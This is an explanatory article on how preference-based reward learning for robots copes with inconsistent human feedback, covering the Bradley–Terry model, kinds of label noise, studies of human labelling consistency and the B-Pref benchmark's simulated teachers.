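# How Robots That Learn Rewards from People Cope with Inconsistent Feedback

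## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watches two short recordings of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical scoring rule to many such answers, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores well. But people's answers conflict. The same person may pick one recording today and the other tomorrow, press the wrong key, or see no difference. How much harm this does depends on the kind of conflict and the fitting method.

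*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates a robot arm feeding a person who cannot lift a spoon, with small spheres on the spoon standing for food. At every time step, the controlling program receives the position of the arm's hand, the angles of its seven joints, the forces on the hand and the position of the person's head. It then outputs an action, which is a small change to each joint angle. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, higher when the step went well, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the return.

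Erickson and colleagues wrote their reward by hand. The robot earns points for bringing the spoon closer and for getting food into the mouth, and loses points for moving fast, pressing hard or spilling. They gave spilled food a weight of 1.0 and hand speed a weight of 0.25, but a diner who chokes easily may care far more about speed than about spills. Comparisons let the robot learn the reward from the diner instead.

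The mathematics dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the model's most notable fields of application. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined the model with deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, whereas similar earlier work had used systems with four and features coded by hand. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as they did when given the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as computed, error-free answers to equally efficient, though each result with human answers came from a single run.

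### The training loop

The robot first feeds the simulated person many times using its current policy, which performs badly at the start, and the program stores each whole episode, or *trajectory*. The program then cuts short clips, or *segments*, from these trajectories and shows the teacher two of them side by side. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, the clips last one or two seconds. Each pair is a *query*. The teacher can choose either clip, call them equally good, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query.

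Next the program fits the *reward model*, a neural network that takes one step's observation and action and returns a number. The comparisons don't identify which moment of a clip decided the teacher's choice, so the program fits step rewards whose totals agree with the choices. If the clips in which food falls keep losing, the steps in which food falls end up with low scores. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy using the fitted reward, the improved policy produces new clips, and the teacher compares those.

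Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten. But each comparison gives the robot very little information, at most one bit.

### From answers to numbers

Write $\hat R(A)$ for the total the reward model gives to clip A. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a teacher preferring A to B is

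$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

The probability that a teacher picks the option with the higher total depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 0.5, a difference of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90. Disagreements are therefore more common when the totals are close. Many researchers multiply the difference by a *rationality constant*, β, to describe how closely a teacher follows the reward. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β goes to infinity the errors vanish. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated teachers, uses β to make some of those teachers err. Researchers cannot separate β from the scale of the reward using choices alone, because a careful teacher with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can give identical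 answers.

Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded answers least surprising. The usual measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L=-\sum\big[\mu\ln P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\ln P(B\succ A)\big],$$

where μ is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the model currently puts the chance of A at 0.9. An answer for A adds 0.105 to the loss, an answer for B adds 2.303, and a tie adds 1.204. Each answer also pulls on the fitted difference with a force of μ − P, which here is +0.1 for A, −0.9 for B and −0.4 for a tie. One contrary answer thus balances nine that agree. Most of what follows comes out of that one line of arithmetic.

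### Five things people call noise

The Bradley–Terry model handles *opposite answers to the same pair* most naturally. If clip A shows a slow spoon, clip B shows a brisk one, and ten answers split seven for A and three for B, the best fit satisfies 7(1 − P) = 3P, where P is the modelled probability that A is preferred. This gives P = 0.7 and a return difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the general rule that, at the best fit, the model's expected number of wins for each item equals the number it actually had. The fit is the same whether the three dissenting answers came from another carer or from the same diner on a bad morning. The model treats the split as a measure of how much better A is, so it rates A slightly higher. If seven people strongly want the slow spoon and three strongly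 want the brisk one, that small difference doesn't match the preference of anyone in either group.

*A random slip* is a wrong key or a lapse of attention, and it can be as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. If there are no slips and A wins ten times out of ten, a larger reward difference always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit, and the difference grows until a limit on the network or an early end to training stops it. If slips flip 10% of those answers, the split becomes nine to one and the best-fitting difference is ln 9, about 2.2. A still ranks higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

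The fitted rewards preserve the order of people's preferences but not their strength. If people prefer a spoon in the mouth to soup in the lap nine times out of ten, and a smooth approach to a very slightly jerky one just as often, the reward gap is 2.2 for both pairs when each is fitted alone. With three clips ranked A, B, C, each pair compared equally often and each split nine to one, the best fit keeps the order and puts about 1.6 between neighbours and 3.3 between the extremes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of those are right by luck, so no predicted probability exceeds 0.95, and a nine-to-one split gives a gap of ln 17, about 2.8. The allowance helps to the extent that the assumed rate is near the real one.

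*A tie* is a definite answer that neither clip is better. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car asking whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. With the 0.5 code, a tie pulls the two returns together exactly as half a vote for each clip would. Four answers for A and six ties therefore give the same loss, at every setting of the model, as seven answers for A and three for B. This means that people who agree that two clips are alike and people who disagree over which is better can give the same loss. For this reason, some later methods give ties their own loss.

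A tie also doesn't prove that the clips are equally good. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. On video, a spoon pressing painfully on the lip may look just like one resting there. Someone who can't see the difference will call the clips a tie, or choose each about half the time over many comparisons, and the standard fit then gives both actions equal reward.

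In a *cycle*, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A diner might prefer the first clip to the second because it spills less, the second to the third because it is gentler, and the third to the first because it is quicker. Each clip wins once and loses once, so by the rule of expected wins, three equal rewards fit best. Every predicted probability is then 0.5, and the loss is 3 ln 2, about 2.08, the same as for a model that had learned nothing. Reversing all three answers gives the same fit. Asking again helps with slips but not with cycles. According to Xing, a single reward can reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. In a cycle where each step splits seven to three, they add up to about 2.5.

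This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points to the Condorcet paradox, in which three labellers with different rankings produce a cycle as a group. If one ranks the clips A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

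More worryingly, the loop condition can fail without any visible cycle. Xing constructs a case in which every majority favours the better item and the fit still ranks the items wrongly. For a small example, suppose A beats B in six answers of ten and C in six of ten, while B beats C in nine of ten. A has 12 wins, B has 13 and C has 5. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks items by total wins, so it puts B first even though A beat both of the others. This can happen when C's flaw (dropped food, say) is obvious next to B but A's merits are hard to see.

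*A coherent criterion the designer did not expect* can look like error even when a person's answers are consistent. If a diner always prefers the spoon to stop a hand's width from the lips and wait, the reward model can fit the answers very well. But a designer who checks them against a reward for bringing the spoon closer will count many as errors, and a program that removes errors would delete the diner's actual preference. Christiano and colleagues saw a benign case in the racing game *Enduro*, where labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing another car and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. An unexpected criterion can also do harm. Xing shows that a steady bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, can fit a Bradley–Terry reward perfectly and still reverse the ranking that the same people would give after careful thought. A search for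 contradictions will not find such a bias, because the answers are consistent.

### Why a policy suffers more than a survey

A company that compares five soups can tolerate most of this. Mistakes made at a steady rate shrink the gaps between the soups' scores but don't change the ranking, and the company doesn't then design a sixth soup to maximise the formula. Robot training does roughly that, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the clips people judged. An overestimate for unusual behaviour therefore matters more than many small errors for common behaviour.

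In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in the feeding scene. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons computed from a hidden true reward, and it predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. The policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. Success in this task usually means that at least 75% of the food reaches the mouth (*Assistive VR Gym*, 2020). The fault was in the learned reward rather than the reinforcement learning, since the learned reward gave the worse policy 277 points and the better one 124. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front, and the model had learned to reward a smaller signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance.

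The gap is positive in front of the face and negative behind the mouth. Ten centimetres in front of the mouth, both rules give a reward of −10, and at the mouth both give 0. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true rule gives −10 again but the learned rule gives +10, so the robot moves the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

All the labels in that experiment were correct. When Tien and colleagues added imperfect teachers, including one that flipped 10% of its answers, test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. So the finding that slips keep the order holds for pairs compared often enough, but it doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour that nobody has compared.

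All of those teachers were programs. In a preprint, *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) also used human answers, but with a planner instead of a trained policy. At each step, the planner simulates 256 possible continuations and favours the ones the reward model scores highest. One of the two authors compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true ranking, and agreed with it on 97.6% of the pairs he decided. The planner's starting policy, copied from demonstrations, opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, but when the planner searched hard for actions that the human-trained reward model scored highly, it opened the drawer in 0 of 20.

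The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs the labeller could not tell apart. With all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did so in 6 of 10 again when 55 random pairs were left out, but in none when the 55 tied pairs were left out instead. This is one labeller on one simulated task, with few runs, so I would not rely on the exact counts. Still, the result suggests that an optimiser may need the order of nearly equal clips, even though a survey could safely ignore it.

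The policy also determines what the teacher sees next, which can help correct earlier mistakes in the reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. Comparing fresh behaviour throughout training guards against this. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a budget of 500 computed answers on the drawer on the planner's own attempts, which raised the average true return under hard search from 504 to 834. But the policy's influence on the clips can also reinforce a mistake. If early answers tilt the reward towards hurried spoon movements, most of the next clips show hurried movements, and the teacher has few gentle ones to choose. A comparison can also correct the spoon behind the head only once a clip of it exists, and outside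 a simulator the robot has to make the movement to produce that clip.

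## Why people's preference labels conflict

Measured rates of conflict in people's answers range from 11% to 60%, but the figures are not comparable. Some researchers checked the answers against a reward that a programmer had written, others against a progress score, and others against the same person's earlier answers. Only the last check can show that a person is inconsistent.

### Checking answers against a reward or a score

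Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested whether people make more mistakes when comparing two clips with similar true returns. The researchers did the labelling themselves, watching pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots walking or running and picking the better clip, with 60 pairs for each size of gap between the true returns. As the gap shrank, their answers matched the true reward less often, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

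Most of these mismatches are probably errors of perception, because the labellers worked from written instructions that matched the reward's priorities. For the two-legged walker, standing upright came first and speed second. According to the instructions for the running task, however, the reward included an exact speed threshold that the labellers didn't know. In a very close pair, one clip may therefore have a higher reward for a reason the labellers couldn't have applied.

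A much larger mismatch appears in labels that people gave for a simulated hand turning a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the reward built into the simulation. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in *pen-human*, whose clips come from human demonstrations, and 55% of the time in *pen-cloned*, which adds clips from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations.

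Yang and colleagues call this noise, and by the usual definition these labels are wrong. But someone who answered by tossing a coin would contradict the reward only half the time. If a person shares the designer's criterion, random slips can raise disagreement towards 50% but not above it. A reliable disagreement rate of 60% would therefore mean that the labellers were following some other criterion, such as a steady grip. Reliability depends on the number of labels. With 100 coin tosses, the standard deviation is five percentage points, so 55% could easily be luck and 60% would be a borderline case.

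Yang and colleagues' method learned to turn the pen quite well from the pen labels, but that doesn't settle whether most of the labels are wrong. Methods that learn from fixed recordings can do well on this family of datasets even with a bad reward, so Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on other data.

On real robots, the conflict is smaller and easier to interpret. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven control policies on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task and ran two unnamed policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. They scored each run from 0 to 100 for the furthest progress it made, then stated a preference and explained it in writing. The preference and the scores disagreed in 11% of the comparisons.

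That figure combines cases where the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score and cases where the scores were equal but the preference was clear. The written explanations suggest that the equal scores were quite reasonable. In one comparison, both policies finished the task, but one was sluggish. In another, both put a cup on the table, after which one arm went back to its starting pose and the other kept grabbing the cup. A score for furthest progress leaves out speed and anything that happens after the task is done. Scoring the policies and choosing between them were different questions, so an evaluator's answers could differ without contradicting each other. Even an evaluator who chose the lower-scoring policy may have preferred a robot that failed carefully to one that came close to succeeding but moved recklessly.

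### Asking the same person twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested whether people would rate the same clip the same way twice. Each of 90 crowdworkers rated 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second 100 clips were the same as the first 100. Nobody told the workers this, and three roboticists who tried the study beforehand did not notice.

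On average, the workers who chose between good and bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Those who gave numbers repeated the exact number for 25.2% of the clips, came within one point for 58.2%, and came within two points for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of rating are about equally consistent if small mismatches don't count. Even with a two-point allowance, two random numbers from 0 to 10 match only about 40% of the time, whereas two random choices between good and bad match half the time. People who favour one part of the scale will match their own ratings by luck more than 40% of the time.

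The good-or-bad result gives a rough error rate. If every answer reverses a settled judgement with the same probability $e$, two answers to the same question agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. Agreement of 76.3% then gives an $e$ of about 0.14, nearly three times the 5% of wrong answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for.

But these workers rated single clips, and their standards changed. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 workers shifted their average rating by more than half a point, or by more than five percentage points if they were choosing between good and bad. Of those 74, 48 became more lenient. A more lenient worker changes many ratings of single clips, but a comparison between two clips stays the same if both gain equally. I therefore expect people to repeat comparisons more reliably than these workers repeated their ratings, at least when the two clips are clearly different.

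Repeated questions also let a researcher separate a different criterion from careless answers. Suppose that a person's settled preference matches the designer's reward on a share $q$ of the pairs, and that each answer reverses the preference with probability $e$. The share of recorded answers that match the reward is then

$$m=q(1-e)+(1-q)e.$$

The repeats give $e$, and the formula then gives $q$. If $e$ is 0.14 and only 40% of the answers match the reward, as in *pen-human*, then $q$ is about 0.36. This person would disagree with the designer even more often if they never slipped. The example combines numbers from different people doing different tasks, so it doesn't describe the actual pen labellers. Their $e$ is unknown because Yang and colleagues compared their labels only with the reward.

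Repeats can't reveal a circular preference, so a researcher has to ask about all three pairs to find one. But slips can produce cycles too. If someone's real ranking is A, B, C, a cycle appears when only the answer about A and C is reversed, or when the other two answers are reversed and that one is not. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

At an error rate of 0.14, about 12% of triples would form a cycle even if the person has a fixed ranking. Random answers would form cycles in 25% of triples. A cycle is good evidence of a circular preference only if it reappears when the researcher repeats the three questions.

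### Where the conflicts come from

*Near-identical clips* come up partly because of how programs choose the questions. Many programs train several reward models at once and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues show that, if all the models make errors of the same typical size, this rule favours pairs with similar true returns. It therefore tends to pick the questions people find hardest. The rule favours these pairs because the logistic curve, which converts a difference in returns into a predicted probability, is steepest when the returns are equal. At that point, an error of half a point either way in the difference moves the probability between 0.38 and 0.62. When the returns differ by three points, the same error moves it only between 0.92 and 0.97.

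To see how often this happens, Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered at random whenever the returns of the two episodes differed by less than 30% of the recent average. Depending on the task, only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by the usual rule differed enough to avoid a random answer. Their own method first trains the robot in distinct behaviours and then favours pairs drawn from different ones, which raised the share to between 29% and 48%. In a small test with 20 answers per run, human labellers also matched the true reward more often on these pairs. But avoiding close pairs can have a drawback, as it did for Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening planner.

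*Missed details and changing criteria* matter more when the recordings are long. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people to compare 36 pairs of recordings of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The participants then rewatched their sessions and described what they had been thinking. All named safety or efficiency as a top priority, but they could overlook less obvious details. They also said they would have considered contact force and power use, which the videos couldn't show.

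One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot would be unable to pick it up. After seeing the robot push a can down and still grab it, he changed the priority he gave to collisions. His early and late answers could easily conflict, even though he was paying attention throughout and the later answers were better informed. Asking him the same question at both points would make this change look like inconsistency. Some of the shifts among Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers may also have come from this kind of learning.

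*Beliefs about what the robot can do* affected that participant's judgement. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such beliefs in an experiment, reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error.

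Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, assuming no ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

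This is reasonable evidence that people's beliefs about the car's abilities affect their answers, but there are other possible explanations. Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos may have changed which answers people felt sure about. Seeing a crash can also make people think about safety, whatever they believe about the car's abilities. The participants' written comments suggested a lower opinion of the car after the crash video, so their beliefs probably changed, but that doesn't show that the change in beliefs affected their answers.

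It is also unclear whether labellers should ignore the robot's limits. A short road along a cliff is best for a car that can hold its line, but a car that can't should take a detour. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with computed labels in a small grid world with cliffs. When the robot acted at random half the time, its average return was −8.45 with labels computed as if it were flawless and −7.36 with labels based on its true error rate. When it acted at random only 10% of the time, the labels that ignored its errors led to the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47.

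People who agree about the reward and the robot can still give opposite labels if some judge results and others judge decisions. The usual method of fitting a reward assumes that people compare the reward collected within each clip, called the *partial return*. People may instead compare *regret*, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. For one step, regret is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best return still obtainable from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ there.

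In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car on a grid. The car loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is six moves away, and the nearest two squares in the opposite direction each hold a coin. Clip A shows the car collecting both coins, and clip B shows it making two moves towards the goal.

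| | Clip A: two coins | Clip B: towards the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best return still to come | 42 | 46 |
| Best total return after this start | 42 | 44 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Clip A is better by two points on partial return, and clip B is better by two points on regret. With β = 1, the partial-return rule predicts that 88% of answers will favour A, while the regret rule predicts that 88% will favour B. If someone judges by regret but the program assumes partial return, the learned reward will undervalue coins or overvalue moves towards the goal. A person who switches between the two rules will give conflicting labels without changing what they want the car to achieve.

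People seem to judge decisions at least some of the time. One RoboArena evaluator gave two runs equal scores but preferred the more decisive one, because the other had nearly solved the task by chance after several attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work by Knox and others in which regret fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did.

### Changing how people answer

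If people don't answer as the model assumes, researchers can change the model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to change the answers. First, they showed people the computed partial return or regret of each clip, and the answers closely followed whichever measure the researchers had chosen. This shows that people can follow either measure, but the method isn't useful in practice because anyone who can compute those numbers already knows the reward.

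They then trained people to apply one of the rules, which also worked well. But in a follow-up experiment, trained people did not apply the rule in a new setting, possibly because the training had tired them. Finally, they changed only the wording of the question. This is the easiest method, but it had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings.

Lyu and colleagues tried to help people notice more details instead of teaching them a rule. Their labelling system highlights the features that make a recording unusual and marks the video frames that show them. It also reorders the questions and gives people feedback on their progress. In a study where 42 people each labelled 105 pairs, those who used the system were significantly more consistent than those who used a conventional interface, and they reported noticing more of the relevant details. They took significantly longer but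 did not report a significantly higher mental load.

One objection is that these methods may change what people express instead of measuring it better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods don't change a person's reward, only how the person turns it into answers. That is a fair defence of their experiments, where the researchers held the reward fixed. But a diner using a feeding robot at home has their own reward, and nobody can observe it to check whether training has helped the diner express it or has only given them a rule to follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research that treats preference labels as survey answers, which depend partly on how the researcher asks, and studies in which people adjusted their answers because they believed the answers would train a system.

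Better consistency doesn't answer the objection either, because a display that highlights speed could make someone perfectly consistent by encouraging them to always choose the faster recording. I think it's safer to give people missing facts than to tell them how to weigh the facts. A force reading can show that a spoon is pressing on someone's lip, and an accurate description of the robot's limits can correct a false belief, but the diner still decides how much each matters. Even then, the choice of which facts to display will influence the answers. A more convincing test than consistency would be to train one robot on ordinary answers and another on answers given with the display, then let the same people use both without knowing which is which.

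## B-Pref: testing with simulated teachers who err

Training a robot on people's answers enough times to trust the result takes a lot of labelling. A single training run for a simulated robot arm can use 20,000 answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, that is 17 to 28 hours of work. Testing one learning method on one task, with ten runs for each of six kinds of teacher, would take at least 1,000 hours.

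Kimin Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* so that researchers could test reward learning without recruiting people to answer queries. A program answers them according to a hidden reward, and the researcher chooses what kind of errors it makes. Earlier tests had mostly used an oracle teacher, which never errs, so they couldn't show how well a method handles wrong answers. B-Pref's erring teachers have since become the usual test of robustness, and other researchers have reused them in tasks such as simulated feeding.

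### How the teacher answers

The program applies the same checks to each query in a fixed order. $R(A)$ is the total that clip A earns under the hidden reward. If both clips earn less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything like the task. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it records a tie as 0.5.

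Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues tied both thresholds to the robot's progress:

$$\delta = 0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $T$ the number in an episode, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current policy's average return. The threshold is thus a tenth of what the policy earns in an average clip. Suppose a walking robot earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode. An average 50-step clip earns 30, so the threshold is 3, and clips worth 30 and 32 count as a tie. Once the robot earns 900 points per episode, the threshold is 4.5, and clips worth 30 and 34 also count as a tie.

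These ties can conflict even though the program makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 3, a clip worth 30 ties with one worth 32, and the clip worth 32 ties with one worth 34, but the program picks the clip worth 34 over the one worth 30. No single reward can reproduce all three answers exactly.

If the program neither skips nor ties, it chooses a clip with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(A)-R_\gamma(B))}},\qquad R_\gamma(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\,r_t(A),$$

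where $r_t(A)$ is the reward at step $t$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with one addition, the factor γ, which imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9 the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight and the first 25 carry less than 7%.

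Finally, the program reverses its choice with probability ε, however obvious the right answer was. The overall chance of recording A is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)$.

Each of the six teachers in the benchmark changes at most one setting.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs more often on close pairs |
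| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ > 0 | Discards pairs of poor clips |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ > 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

The paper's appendix gives ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which must be a misprint, because that setting is the oracle.

The Mistake teacher gives the same answer 82% of the time when asked the same question twice, slightly more often than the crowdworkers who rated Yu and colleagues' clips good or bad. The Myopic teacher always gives the same answer because each clip has one fixed weighted total. Its labels can still be wrong, but repeating a question would not reveal the errors.

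The Stoc teacher is right 73% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by one point and 95% of the time when they differ by three. But a one-point difference can matter more in one task than in another. Multiplying all the rewards in a task by ten could raise the teacher's accuracy on a pair of clips from 57% to 95% without changing the best policy. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for scale but left β at 1, so the Stoc teacher may be much more erratic in one task than in another.

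### The learning methods and the tasks

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, which differ in how the policy learns. Both train three reward networks with the cross-entropy loss and ask the teacher about the pairs on which the networks disagree most.

PrefPPO is a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO improves the policy using only recent behaviour, which it then discards. This suits a reward that keeps changing during training, because no outdated scores remain in memory, but the robot needs a lot of practice.

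Three of the four *B-Pref* researchers had published PEBBLE earlier in 2021. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past behaviour and learns from it repeatedly. This reduces the practice the robot needs, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores all the stored behaviour after every update. Wrong labels that distort the reward model will also distort all of those scores.

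PEBBLE also has the robot explore before anyone answers a query. During this phase, the robot gets more reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The teacher then has varied clips to compare instead of many clips of random twitching. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration phase, so the two methods differ mainly in how they train the policy.

In two of the tasks, a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped) had to walk. In the other two, a robot arm pressed a button or swept an object into a hole. The robots received measurements of their own state instead of camera images, and the hidden reward gave them credit throughout the task. The walking robots learned from up to 2,000 answers and the arms from up to 20,000.

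For walking, the score was the *normalised return*,

$$\frac{\text{average true return after learning from preferences}}{\text{average true return after learning from the true reward}},$$

so a score of 1 means that the preferences worked as well as the hidden reward itself. For the arms it was the rate of success. Lee and colleagues trained each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one lucky run from deciding a comparison, but it also hides rare failures. If two robots in ten fell over every time, the interquartile mean would barely show it, and for a robot that feeds people those two would matter most. The appendix also plots the ordinary mean.

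### What the wrong labels did

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, especially with the robot arms. Both methods performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues leave the Myopic teacher out of their discussion.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that the return of existing methods fell by as much as 73% on some datasets as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 20%. The paper introduces a competing method, and this was the worst case in its comparison, so typical losses are smaller.

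When people compare the same two clips often enough, random errors don't change which clip they prefer overall, but in these experiments the program rarely repeats a pair. With 2,000 answers and a 10% error rate, about 200 labels are wrong, and the reward network can usually correct for them only by generalising from similar clips.

The more surprising result came from Quadruped, where the Equal and Skip teachers led to better policies than the oracle did. Lee and colleagues don't test why. One likely reason for the Equal teacher's success is that the oracle fully prefers one clip however small the difference. If one clip earns 30.01 and the other 30.00, the oracle's label is correct, but it trains the model to separate the two as firmly as it would separate walking from falling. Labeling the pair a tie trains the model to rate them about equally. This doesn't explain the Skip teacher's success,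 since that teacher drops pairs in which both clips are poor. Perhaps the order of two failed attempts at walking provides little information about how to walk.

Ties also affect which questions are worth asking. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs where the model's predictions were least certain gave higher returns than picking pairs at random, even though the Equal teacher answered more of those questions with a tie. That supports asking hard questions when the teacher can say that two clips look the same. A person who guesses instead of declaring a tie would mislabel many of these pairs.

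Lee and colleagues also tried *label smoothing*, a common remedy for wrong labels that replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. When they trained PEBBLE on Walker five times with 500 answers from the Mistake teacher, it helped only marginally. This may be because smoothing weakens correct answers proportionally more than wrong ones. If A is the right choice and the model gives it a 0.9 chance, smoothing halves the pull of an answer for A, from 0.1 to 0.05, but cuts the pull of a mistaken answer for B only from 0.9 to 0.85.

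Lee and colleagues say this follows Christiano and colleagues, but the two corrections differ. Christiano and colleagues changed the prediction rather than the labels, replacing the model's probability $P$ with $0.9P+0.05$ before computing the loss. The table shows how strongly a single answer for B shifts a model that favours A.

| Model's chance of A | Ordinary fit | Smoothed labels | Changed prediction |
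|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

When the adjustment is applied to the model's prediction, a confident model mostly ignores an answer that contradicts it. This helps if the answer is a mistake but does harm if the model is wrong. Either way, the poor result for smoothed labels isn't evidence against Christiano and colleagues' version.

### How closely the teachers resemble people

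Lee and colleagues gave each teacher one fault to measure its effect alone. They acknowledge that a teacher with only one fault may not match a real person, and point out that researchers can combine faults. But several human faults are missing. The Mistake teacher is as likely to err on its last answer as on its first, so it doesn't simulate fatigue. All the teachers use the same hidden reward throughout, so none simulates a person changing their mind about what matters, as the participant in Lyu and colleagues' study did after seeing the robot recover a fallen can.

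The Mistake teacher's errors also don't depend on what the clips show. A person who can't see how hard a spoon is pressing, by contrast, will repeatedly misjudge the same kind of clip, and the reward model can learn that error as a rule. Random errors are easier to detect, particularly for a method such as RIME, which looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions.

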